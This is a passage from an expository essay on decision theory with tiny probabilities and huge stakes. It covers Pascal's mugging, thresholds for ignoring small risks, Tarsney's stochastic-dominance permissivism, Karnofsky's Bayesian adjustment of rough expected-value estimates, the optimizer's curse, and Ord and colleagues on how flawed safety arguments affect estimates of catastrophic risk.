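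Ignoring small probabilities can also lead you to risk large losses. Suppose you have a 98% chance of receiving $1. For the remaining 2%, you can choose either nothing or a coin toss between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000. On its own, the coin toss is obviously worse than nothing. But within the larger gamble, the chance of losing the million is only 1%. Kosonen calculates that if you ignore the best 1% and worst 1% of outcomes, the gamble is worth $1 with the coin toss and about $0.99 with nothing. You therefore prefer to include the coin toss, however large the loss. This reversal also exposes you to a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that together are certain to lose you money.

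Tail discounting doesn't always justify refusing the mugger, either. Whether an outcome lies in the tail depends on everything else that might happen to you. If someone already thinks she has a 1% chance of going to heaven, a thousand quadrillion happy days is not an extreme outcome for her, because she has that chance of something at least as good without the mugger's help. Under tail discounting, the mugger's offer then counts in full, and she should pay.

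We could avoid this by measuring gains and losses relative to what would happen if she refused. The mugger's offer is then an extreme gain whatever she believes about heaven. But this version ignores background uncertainty, so anyone who follows it must sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option. The Egyptology argument showed the same for critics of fanaticism in general.

### Ignoring what you know will not happen

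Perhaps what you know, rather than a numerical threshold, should determine which possibilities you ignore. Kosonen describes a version of discounting, developed by Hong among others, in which you first set aside every possibility that conflicts with what you know and then maximize expected utility. If Pascal knows that the mugger will not deliver a thousand quadrillion happy days, the offer is worth nothing to him.

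Knowledge depends on more than probability. Many philosophers think you can't know before the draw that your lottery ticket will lose, even if its chance of winning is one in ten million. Yet you may know that you will be at work tomorrow, although the chance that something will prevent you is higher than that. A related proposal is to ignore states of the world that would be highly abnormal. Nothing abnormal has to happen for a ticket to win a fair lottery, but much of what we believe about the world would have to be wrong for the mugger to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. These views can therefore allow us to ignore the mugger's claim while still counting the chance of winning an ordinary lottery, even when that chance is far below Buffon's threshold.

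However, the division problem returns in another form. If you know, for each of the 100 ways the job could kill you, that it will not happen, it seems you can combine these pieces of knowledge and conclude that the job is safe. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to deny either that you know each of the 100 things or that you can always combine what you know in this way.

We may also not be able to act on knowledge so freely. If you may ignore the possibility that the mugger is honest, then you should accept a penny in return for a promise to undergo torture if he is honest. Few people would be comfortable with that bet. Similarly, a driver who knows that she will get home safely tonight would have no reason to fasten her seat belt. We could say that she stops knowing this once she considers whether to fasten it, but then Pascal may also stop knowing that the mugger is lying once he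 considers whether to hand over his wallet.

### One in a million as public policy

Regulators have long used thresholds to identify de minimis risks, which are so small that an authority may ignore them. In 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration set the limit for residues of certain animal drugs in food at a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, after initially proposing one in 100 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable. It has defended that level by noting that a person's overall risk of dying, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in 100 per year.

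This again uses Buffon's method of comparing a risk with those people already live with. The figure is a round number, and much depends on whether we apply it to a year or a lifetime, and to one person or a whole population. A risk of one in a million per year amounts to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years. If each of 60 million people runs that annual risk, about 60 of them will die of it every year.

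In Kosonen's example of celebratory gunfire, someone fires into the air above a dense crowd. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will almost certainly hit somebody. If each person ignores their own risk, the shot is a better prospect for everyone in the crowd than no shot. Discounters who want to condemn it must therefore reject ex ante Pareto.

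Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) make a similar objection to de minimis rules. Applied simply, such a rule can lead us to ignore a death that is certain to happen if the risk is spread across enough people. To avoid that, we would have to know how all the small risks add up, which people with limited time and information usually don't.

Yoaav Isaacs (2016) argues against Smith that permission to ignore small probabilities, combined with another principle Smith accepts, leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. A simple case shows how risks can build up. If each press of a button pays one cent and carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 will treat every press as free money. A million presses would earn them $10,000 if they survived, but they would have about a 63% chance of dying.

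Smith and Monton reply that we should evaluate similar choices together. This handles the button case if you know in advance that you will press it many times, but it helps less if the choices come unexpectedly or if many people each press once.

Regulators can defend a threshold more easily. Investigating a hazard takes time and money, and a one-in-a-million risk to one person may not justify the effort. An agency that ignores such risks can still be acting on expected value, using the threshold as a convenient rule for deciding what to investigate. This defence depends on the stakes being modest, so it doesn't justify ignoring a tiny chance of 10¹⁸ happy days.

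### Where to draw the line

Discounters also need to justify where they set the threshold. A reader of Sotala's post imagined a person with a lifespan of 80 years and a catastrophe so bad that it outweighs everything else. If the threshold is one occurrence per lifetime, the person should devote their life to preventing the catastrophe if it happens every 79.99 years on average, but ignore it if it happens every 80.01 years.

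Wherever the threshold is set, probabilities just above it remain as troublesome as before. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if value has no upper limit, any sure good is worse than some finite prize at a probability just above the threshold. In the devil's tickets case, someone who follows expected value but refuses any ticket whose chance of working is below the threshold would still keep trading until their chance was close to it.

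| Threshold | Swaps you accept | Your chance of living at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | about 9,200 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | about 11,900 | about 1 in 145,000 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | about 35,200 | about 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Even with Buffon's threshold, you almost certainly die that night. To stop you while your odds were still good, the threshold would have to be something like 90%, and nobody thinks we should ignore probabilities that large.

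One reply is that the threshold is vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains. There doesn't have to be an exact probability at which a risk begins to matter, and this removes some of the absurdity of caring about 79.99 years and not 80.01. But vagueness alone doesn't stop the mugger. If the weight we give a probability fades gradually as it gets smaller, he only has to raise his offer, as with Buchak's theory. To stop him, the weight must reach zero somewhere, even if we can't say exactly where.

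Monton replies that the threshold may differ between people. That is plausible for choices about one's own life, where we accept that some people are more cautious than others. Kosonen finds it less convincing in ethics. If two donors disagree about whether a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a city is better than saving one person for certain, it is odd to say that both are right because they chose different thresholds.

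The threshold might also vary with the choice at hand, as Smith's does. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of discounting, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that varying the threshold only replaces one of these problems with the other.

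## Middle positions that leave many long shots optional

Most of the views so far imply either that Pascal must pay the mugger or that he must refuse. Both choices might instead be rational. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) defends a rule that permits either taking or declining many long shots, though not all.

### Methuselah's choice

The rule is that you may choose any option unless another available option stochastically dominates it. Option A dominates option B if

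P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every level of value x, and
P(A ≥ x) > P(B ≥ x) for at least one x.

Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though it pays less on heads. Both give you a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives you any chance of $2.

Hardly any decision theorist disputes that we should reject dominated options, and Wilkinson's Egyptology argument already relied on this. Tarsney makes the more unusual claim that rationality requires nothing else.

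In his main example, Methuselah is the only being who will ever exist, and he has one choice to make. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. The gamble has an expected value of 150 happy years.

| Happy years | With the sure option | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 100% | 10% |
| At least 1,500 | 0% | 10% |

Neither option dominates, so Methuselah may choose either. The same is true of any sure thing and any long shot compared in isolation. However large the prize, the sure thing gives you a better chance of getting at least the sure amount.

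Now suppose Methuselah also has a magic box. After he has chosen, the box will generate a random number and add that many happy years to his total, or unhappy years if the number is negative. The number comes from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with a 50% chance of falling between −10,000 and 10,000.

| Total happy years, including the box | With the sure option | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
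| At least −10,000 | 75.16% | 75.22% |
| At least 0 | 50.32% | 50.47% |
| At least 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| At least 1,500 | 45.57% | 45.73% |
| At least 10,000 | 25.16% | 25.26% |

The gamble is slightly ahead at every level, including those not in the table, so Methuselah must take it. He can no longer argue that the sure option guarantees him 100 happy years, because the number in the box might cancel them. In the earlier example, the distant planet's population depended on whether the gamble would pay off. Here the number in the box is independent of whether the gamble pays off, but it still makes the gamble dominant.

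### Spread and tails

Tarsney explains how this works with a simpler gamble, where the choice is between doing nothing and taking an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The background is all the value in the world that your choice does not affect. For any level x of total value, a successful gamble lifts the total from below x to at least x if the background is no more than two lives short of x. A failed gamble drops the total below x if the background is at least x but less than one life above it.

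Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble is ahead at x if the background is more likely to lie in the two-life stretch just below x than in the one-life stretch just above it. Since the lower stretch is twice as long, this holds at every x provided the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives.

Whether the condition is met depends on the spread of the background distribution and the thickness of its tails. It is easy to meet if your uncertainty covers billions of lives, because neighbouring totals are then almost equally probable, but it fails if you know the background almost exactly.

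The tails matter because a dominant gamble must give at least as good a chance of reaching every total, even extremely bad ones. In a normal distribution, the bell curve, the density falls more and more steeply towards the extremes. Far enough into the bad tail, the stretch above x is many times more probable than the stretch below, so the gamble has a lower chance than the alternative of reaching x. Tarsney therefore assumes tails that thin out no faster than exponentially, which limits how much the density can change over any fixed distance. He proves that, with such tails, any gamble with a higher expected value becomes dominant once the spread is large enough.

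He thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the world should have this kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows an upper limit to the size of the universe, or whether the average life in it is good or bad. If you give even a little credence to a distribution with thick tails, your overall distribution has thick tails too, because far enough out the thick-tailed one supplies nearly all the probability. This is a good argument for thick tails, but we can't infer from it how wide the spread is.

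### Where the line falls

Long shots with very small probabilities remain optional. Saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching a total x by the probability that the background total falls short of x by no more than one life. A long shot with probability p can raise that chance by at most p, however large the prize. If p is smaller than the increase from the sure rescue for some x, the long shot cannot stochastically dominate the rescue.

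To show the effect, Tarsney assumes a deliberately modest background, which has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. The gamble in the table below has a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving the number of lives shown. The alternative is again to do nothing.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Higher expected value if p is above | Dominant if p is above |
|---|---|---|
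| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.000025% | 0.30% |

With the smallest prize, the rule is almost as strict as expected value. Raising the prize beyond 2,000 lives hardly changes the probability needed for dominance, so a mugger gains little by offering more.

Tarsney estimates that, in our actual situation, a long shot can dominate saving one life for certain only if its probability is above roughly one in a billion. This assumes that our uncertainty about the background spans about a billion lives. He thinks the true spread is probably much larger, which would lower the threshold. Even then, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ might be small enough to ignore, even with 10⁵² lives at stake.

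The line is roughly the value of the sure good divided by the spread of the background. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal cared about everyone's happiness equally, so that uncertainty about the whole world mattered to him. His wallet is worth one happy day, and a life contains about 30,000 days. If the spread is a billion lives, the line is at about 3 in 10¹⁴. His credence of 1 in 10¹⁶ is below it, so he may keep his wallet. If the spread is a trillion lives, the line drops to about 3 in 10¹⁷, and he must pay.

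Tarsney accepts that the rule may therefore require some gambles that seem absurd. He thinks this would mean the case for those gambles is better than we had realised, because the arguments for rejecting dominated options are stronger than our intuitions about muggers.

### Distant galaxies and wide permissions

It seems odd that your duty to take a risk could depend on how uncertain you are about creatures in galaxies you will never affect. Tarsney replies with the case of Alice, a utilitarian who has Methuselah's two options and the same uncertainty about total welfare elsewhere in the universe. She doesn't care whether happy years belong to one life or many, so she has the same reason as Methuselah to take the gamble.

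Someone who cares about the difference she makes rather than the total can resist this comparison, because nobody lives through the combined result of Alice's choice and the distant galaxies in the way Methuselah will live through the combined result of his choice and the box. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, holds that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, but she disputes that claim.

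There is also a milder version of the problem from the Indology argument. If Methuselah could open the box before choosing, he would be free to take the sure 100 years whatever number he found. He knows this, but while the box is closed, he still has to take the gamble.

The opposite complaint is that the rule permits too much. Without background uncertainty, the rule allows you to choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, or even a 1% chance of saving 1,001 people over saving 1,000 for certain. Tarsney answers that background uncertainty removes most of this freedom, and even the modest uncertainty in the table above rules out both choices.

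His answer works less well for a person choosing only for herself, because her background uncertainty may be much smaller. It also means the rule gives no guidance on gambles below the line, so you may either give away everything you own for a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a prize large enough to compensate or ignore that chance completely.

In some cases, though, the rule gives more guidance than expected value. By expected value, a 1% chance of an infinite reward is as good as a 10% chance, which was one of the problems with Pascal's wager. The 10% chance is dominant if the options are otherwise the same, so the rule requires you to choose it. Similarly, the rule requires you to prefer a St Petersburg game with an extra dollar added to every prize over the ordinary game, although both have infinite expected value.

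### Going round in a circle

Some people think that taking extreme long shots is irrational, not merely optional. Tarsney calls this view anti-fanaticism. In its narrow form, the view is that for some sure good and some small enough probability, you must prefer the sure good to that probability of any prize, however great.

He argues that the narrow form does not cover most real decisions. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without her vote and a very slightly higher chance with it. Staying at home gives her an extra hour of television whoever wins. No outcome here is improbable, but her vote changes the probabilities very little. If it is absurd to give up a large sure benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something vast, it seems just as absurd to give it up to raise the chance of that vast outcome from 50% by one in a trillion.

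General anti-fanaticism covers both cases. On this view, there is an improvement large enough, and a probability small enough, that you should always prefer improving every possible outcome by that amount to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart those two outcomes are.

Tarsney proves that this requirement makes your preferences circular. The example below illustrates the proof with unrealistic numbers. The improvement is one more life saved, the small probability is 25%, and there are four equally likely cases.

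| Option | Lives saved in case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

To compare A and B, imagine starting with no lives saved in case 1 and four in each of the others. You can save one more life in every case, which gives you B, or raise case 1 from zero to four, which gives you A. Raising case 1 has only a 25% probability of making a difference, so you must prefer B. The same reasoning makes you prefer C to B, D to C, and A to D. If the small probability were one in a million, the cycle of preferences would have a million steps.

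The proof rests on three assumptions that Tarsney considers very plausible. The first is that for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. The second is that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse outcome for certain. The third is that if you prefer each option in a series to the one before, you do not prefer the first to the last. These assumptions are weaker than the premises of the devil's tickets or the Egyptology argument. The conclusion is also weaker, because the proof shows only that we are not required to refuse every extreme long shot, not that we are required to take them.

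The proof also implies that tiny shifts in probability can decide a choice even when value has a ceiling. Suppose the value of n good lives is n/(n + k), where k is a trillion, and the future will contain a million trillion good lives, apart from a one-in-a-billion risk that it contains none. Removing the risk adds about 10⁻⁹ to expected value, while a certain gain of a trillion good lives adds only about half as much. Someone with this ceiling would therefore remove the risk. Without a ceiling, expected value favours the extra trillion lives by a factor of 1,000.

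Tail discounting has a similar gap. It ignores only the best and worst extremes of each option, so it gives full weight to a tiny shift in the middle of the range, such as a slight increase in a candidate's 50% chance of winning.

### Two rules for refusing anyway

Tarsney constructs two rules for people who still want to refuse in every such case. The first, Compact EU, maximizes expected utility with a ceiling and a floor that outcomes can reach. Suppose utility rises with each life saved up to a million and then stays flat. An improvement that saves a million people whatever happens guarantees maximum utility, so no shift in probability can be better. But once you have saved a million people, you no longer care about saving one more. You must either deny that saving that person makes the outcome better or be indifferent between a better outcome and a worse one.

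The second rule, quantile discounting, orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the options at each percentile, median with median and so on. If the long shot is better only over a very small share of the percentiles, and the safe option is better over a large enough share, you choose the safe option. Unlike tail discounting, this rule ignores an advantage over very few percentiles wherever they fall.

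Quantile discounting fits the intuition against long shots better than Compact EU does, but it leads to the circular preferences shown in the table. At each step, the earlier option is better over only a quarter of the range and the later one is better over the rest, so a rule that ignores advantages that small recommends every step. Tarsney regards this as a serious drawback. With a realistic threshold, the circle would be extremely long and so hard to exploit, but the preferences would still be circular.

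### Leaving the choice open

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt permissivism, the view that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. In particular, you may have an incomplete ranking, with no preference between a sure thing and a long shot. This is different from finding them equally good, because adding a dollar to one of them need not settle the matter. (Imprecise credences can also make a ranking incomplete, but here the gap can remain when every probability is exact.)

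An incomplete ranking can leave you worse off after several choices. You might give up a sure $100 for a long shot, since you have no preference between them, then give up the long shot for a sure $99 for the same reason, and so lose a dollar for nothing.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, addresses this by adding requirements on plans. If you turn down the $100, you must intend not to accept the $99 later, because doing both is worse than taking the $100. Your earlier choices then fill some of the gaps in your ranking. This protects you only if you do not change your mind, and he thinks you are allowed to change it.

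The book defends a view called Constrained Permissivism. Under this view, you may rank options by any utility function that has a ceiling and a floor and always rises with value, or you may leave your ranking of long shots incomplete. The view also holds that full fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism are both irrational.

Tarsney's case against fanaticism uses games like St Petersburg, which a fanatic can prefer to every prize the game might pay. Suppose you can have either an ordinary ticket for such a game or a better one that pays more for every outcome. If you take the better ticket, you will later be able to swap your winnings for a new ticket that is worse than the ordinary one. A fanatic knows they would make that swap whatever they won, so they take the ordinary ticket now. But they would have been better off, however the coin fell, if they had taken the better ticket and kept the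 winnings. Tarsney grants that a fanatic could accept this result as a peculiarity of games with infinitely many possible prizes. His view also lets you come very close to fanaticism, since you may set the ceiling as high as you like.

In the book, he still thinks that many long shots are optional and that background uncertainty makes many others compulsory. But in 2019 he proposed that rational choice requires only avoiding dominated options, and he now treats that as a minimum and adds limits on plans. The 2019 rule allowed you to maximize expected value in any single choice with finite expected values, but he now thinks it is irrational to plan to do so in every choice without limit.

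His fuller account of the background also includes uncertainty about how many animals have lived and whether their lives were good. This widens the spread, which makes more long shots compulsory, at least for someone who adds up everyone's welfare impartially. Tarsney considers a donor who can use $3,500 to save one life or to reduce the risk of human extinction. He puts the chance that the donation secures a vast future between about 1 in 700 trillion and 1 in 300 billion. The probability above which reducing the risk dominates saving the life falls within this range, and he thinks a careful analysis would very likely favour reducing the risk.

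He doesn't think the same reasoning extends to every precaution. You might unknowingly be carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity, and maximizing expected value might require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day. The chance that this would save humanity is so small compared with the burden that dominance probably doesn't require it, so you may go to work as usual.

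## Distrusting the estimate

Perhaps the rule of maximizing expected value is sound, and Pascal's mistake is to apply it to a guess he has not corrected for error. Such guesses can be very rough. Tarsney's highest estimate of his donor's chance of securing a vast future was more than 2,000 times his lowest.

The best-known defence of this view is *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which published it and recommends charities to donors. Karnofsky criticises people who multiply several rough guesses together, admit that the result could be far too high or far too low, and then give to whichever charity has the highest figure. Someone who reasons like this might let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, because he has made a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two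 lives.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky explains why with a formula from a website that ranks beers:

score = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C

Here v is the number of reviews, R is their average, C is the average for all beers (3.66 at the time), and m is a number the site had set at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews, each giving the average score C. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

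Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of the error instead. Suppose your experience of what actions usually achieve gives you a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. You then receive an estimate X, whose error is also normal, with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, your new expected value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

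(0/1² + X/s²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the error is as large as the estimate, which seems generous to a mugger. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is highest when X is 1. Beyond that, each increase in the mugger's offer makes it less attractive.

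A flat discount does not have this effect. If you assume a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless, the offer still has an expected value of 0.0001 × X, and the mugger can offset the discount by naming a larger X. Karnofsky thinks people who apply such discounts believe they are being cautious when their correction is far too small.

Unlike the leverage and complexity penalties, this adjustment depends on how well supported the estimate is. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) says he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would not pay a stranger in the street who claimed to offer the same chance. He therefore accepts long shots when the odds are reliable, and several readers pointed out that his 2011 argument is compatible with expected value as a goal.

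### The optimiser's curse

Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest of several estimates will probably be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and recommended correcting for it with Bayesian methods, which they called "disciplined skepticism". In their simplest example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 100 such options, the average rises to about 2.5.

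The curse is weaker when some options really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results, but disappointment still fell in the corrected figures as the gaps between the true values grew.

The problem is worst when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose a donor compares ten worthless charities. The estimates for nine of them have a typical error of 1, and the estimate for the tenth has a typical error of 100. The tenth charity will have the highest estimate almost half the time, and when it does, it will seem to be worth about 80. Someone who searches strange scenarios for the highest expected value faces a similar problem, because the scenarios they know least about have the most extreme estimates.

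Shrinking the estimates corrects for this. It can also change which option ranks first when the errors differ in size, because the roughest estimates shrink the most. If the errors are all the same size, every estimate shrinks by the same proportion towards the same mean, and the ranking doesn't change.

The optimizer's curse also applies to choices made without explicit calculations. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities informally is still picking the one that seems best, based on uncertain and possibly biased impressions.

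### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky doubts that anyone can make the adjustment exactly, because it is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with everything people do for others. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes a less formal way to limit the influence of unreliable estimates.

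His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker puts everything into one calculation. She halves the vaccination estimate twice, once for possible errors in the figures and once for doubts about the organisation. She cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other reasons. These cuts leave the vaccination estimate at a quarter of its original value and the space estimate at 1/8,000. Space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher than the one for vaccination, and counting enough future lives easily makes it that high.

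A cluster thinker looks at the choice from several perspectives and weighs each conclusion by its robustness, meaning how likely it is to survive further information and thought. She treats the space calculation as a weak reason to favour space research. She trusts expert opinion and the track record of similar charities more, and both favour vaccination. She gives an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times better.

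Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions from this approach. First, a single bad input can make the result of a long calculation badly wrong. Hanson's case for cryonics, for example, depends on ten conditions, and he gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of them really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the final figure is tens of thousands of times too high. Second, successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one outlier dominate. If one model differed from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰, the system's designers would suspect a coding error.

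The approach has drawbacks, some of which Karnofsky acknowledges. A cluster thinker may give "this charity is better run" the same weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". Her reasoning is also hard for others to check, and he thinks sequence thinking is better for discovering important new ideas. Limiting how much a shaky argument can count, however high the stakes, also works much like a ceiling on value. Such a limit needs a separate justification if the aim is still to maximize expected value.

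In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky treats each perspective as a model that gives its own expected value for an action, with a probability distribution for what that value would be if he improved the model. Suppose his best guess is that a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives. Taken literally, that is 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. But if he is so unsure of the guess that improving the model could change the expected value to almost anything up to 10⁴⁹ lives, combining the guess with his ordinary expectations about donations hardly changes those expectations.

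The result depends on how Karnofsky combines the models. He multiplies the distributions together, so a vague model has little effect on a more definite one. If we instead treat the models as rival hypotheses and average them, a one-in-a-million credence in the model that predicts 10⁴⁴ lives still adds 10³⁸ lives to the expected total. He uses medians because the means came out unrealistically high with the distributions he had chosen, though he believes the same general points hold for means. But an expected value is a mean, and the median value of a mugger's offer is zero even without his adjustment.

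### How thick the tail is

The shrinkage in Karnofsky's first model is so strong because a normal prior makes extreme values almost impossible. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, calculates that under this prior a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less probable than a value at the mean. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, paid for his article and had an interest in the answer.)

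A thicker-tailed prior gives a very different result. The table compares the normal prior with a Cauchy prior that puts half its probability between −1 and 1. The error is normally distributed in both cases, with a standard deviation equal to the estimate.

| Estimate | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.95 |

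With the Cauchy prior, the mugger neither gains nor loses much by raising his offer from a thousand to a million. This is a borderline case because, for large X, the probability of a value of at least X falls in proportion to 1/X. If it falls more slowly, the adjusted value grows without limit as the mugger raises his offer.

Karnofsky agrees that the main question is whether this probability falls faster than X rises. He expects that any prior where it doesn't will have strange and problematic implications. Kaas objects that we can't justify a probability by the sensible decisions it leads to. Some readers made the same objection to the leverage penalty.

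The evidence about charities does not fit a normal prior. Kaas cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Yet a normal prior puts the chance that a charity is even seven standard deviations above the median at less than one in a hundred billion. Shulman also argues that such a prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a very long future, then some past work, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, was immensely valuable. If we are practically certain that no charity can be that valuable, we must conclude that humanity has no such future.

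Karnofsky answered that all models simplify and that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. He also said that rough calculations have often predicted enormous benefits, few of which have appeared. This is a good reason for scepticism, but Kaas doubts that it is strong enough. If ten projects each had a 10% chance of enormous success, all ten would still fail about 35% of the time.

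A prior can also be sceptical and still be overcome by evidence. In one of Kaas's examples, a charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the probability that it saves at least X is (10/X)^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second kind of charity is 1,000 times rarer but saves 100 times as many lives, so evidence for it only has to be about ten times stronger to make up the difference.

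Kaas suggests testing your prior for an extreme claim by imagining a coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is fair if the claim is false. If thirty heads in a row would make you take the claim seriously, your prior for it can't be much lower than one in a billion.

You also risk correcting for the same doubt twice. If the person who made an estimate already lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, you have reason to adjust it further only to the extent that your prior differs from theirs.

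None of this means anyone has to pay the mugger. Karnofsky argued in 2011 against giving to a cause just because there might be some chance of a vast benefit, and Kaas accepts that a charity needs a better case than that. But the formula alone cannot show that a particular long shot is worthless, because the result depends on how often extreme outcomes really occur.

### When the argument may be flawed

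Errors in an estimate can also make a disaster more probable than it seems. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of a catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

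Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The catastrophe is about a thousand times more probable than the scientists calculated, and almost all of that probability comes from the second term. If the first figure were 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹, the total would hardly change.

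The correction almost always increases a very small probability, because there is so little room for it to fall, but it makes little difference to one that is already substantial. If allowing for a flawed argument adds 0.001 percentage points to a 10% risk, the change is negligible, but the same addition doubles a 0.001% risk. Ord and colleagues add that correcting an estimate is worth the effort only when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same chance of a house fire does not.

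They distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay generates heat inside it.
- The model may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked reactions involving lithium-7.
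- The calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

The probability that the argument is sound is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. This assumes that mistakes in the calculation are independent of whether the theory and model are adequate. The paper takes a rough figure from retractions of published articles, which suggest that more than one argument in a thousand has a serious flaw.

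The formula also applies to the paper itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and we should accept the scientists' figure of 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶. Their method still raises the total to about 10⁻⁷, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance.

Karnofsky objected that this is the kind of ad hoc adjustment he opposes. Ord replied that it is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for cases like this one and the mugger's. Despite this disagreement, both combine the result of an argument with what they would believe without it. Karnofsky assumes that, without an argument, an action has roughly ordinary value, so he lowers extravagant estimates. Ord and colleagues assume that a disaster is more probable than one in a billion without a sound safety argument, so they raise the estimate.

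### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One concern was that a collider might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything around them into more of the same. Another was that it might create a black hole that consumed the planet.

A common reply is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars we observe. In a safety study for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, physicists used a version of this argument to estimate that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times higher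 than the risk they had calculated.

The case for the collider's safety contained a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers would exist only on planets that had escaped, even in a universe where such disasters often destroyed planets. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

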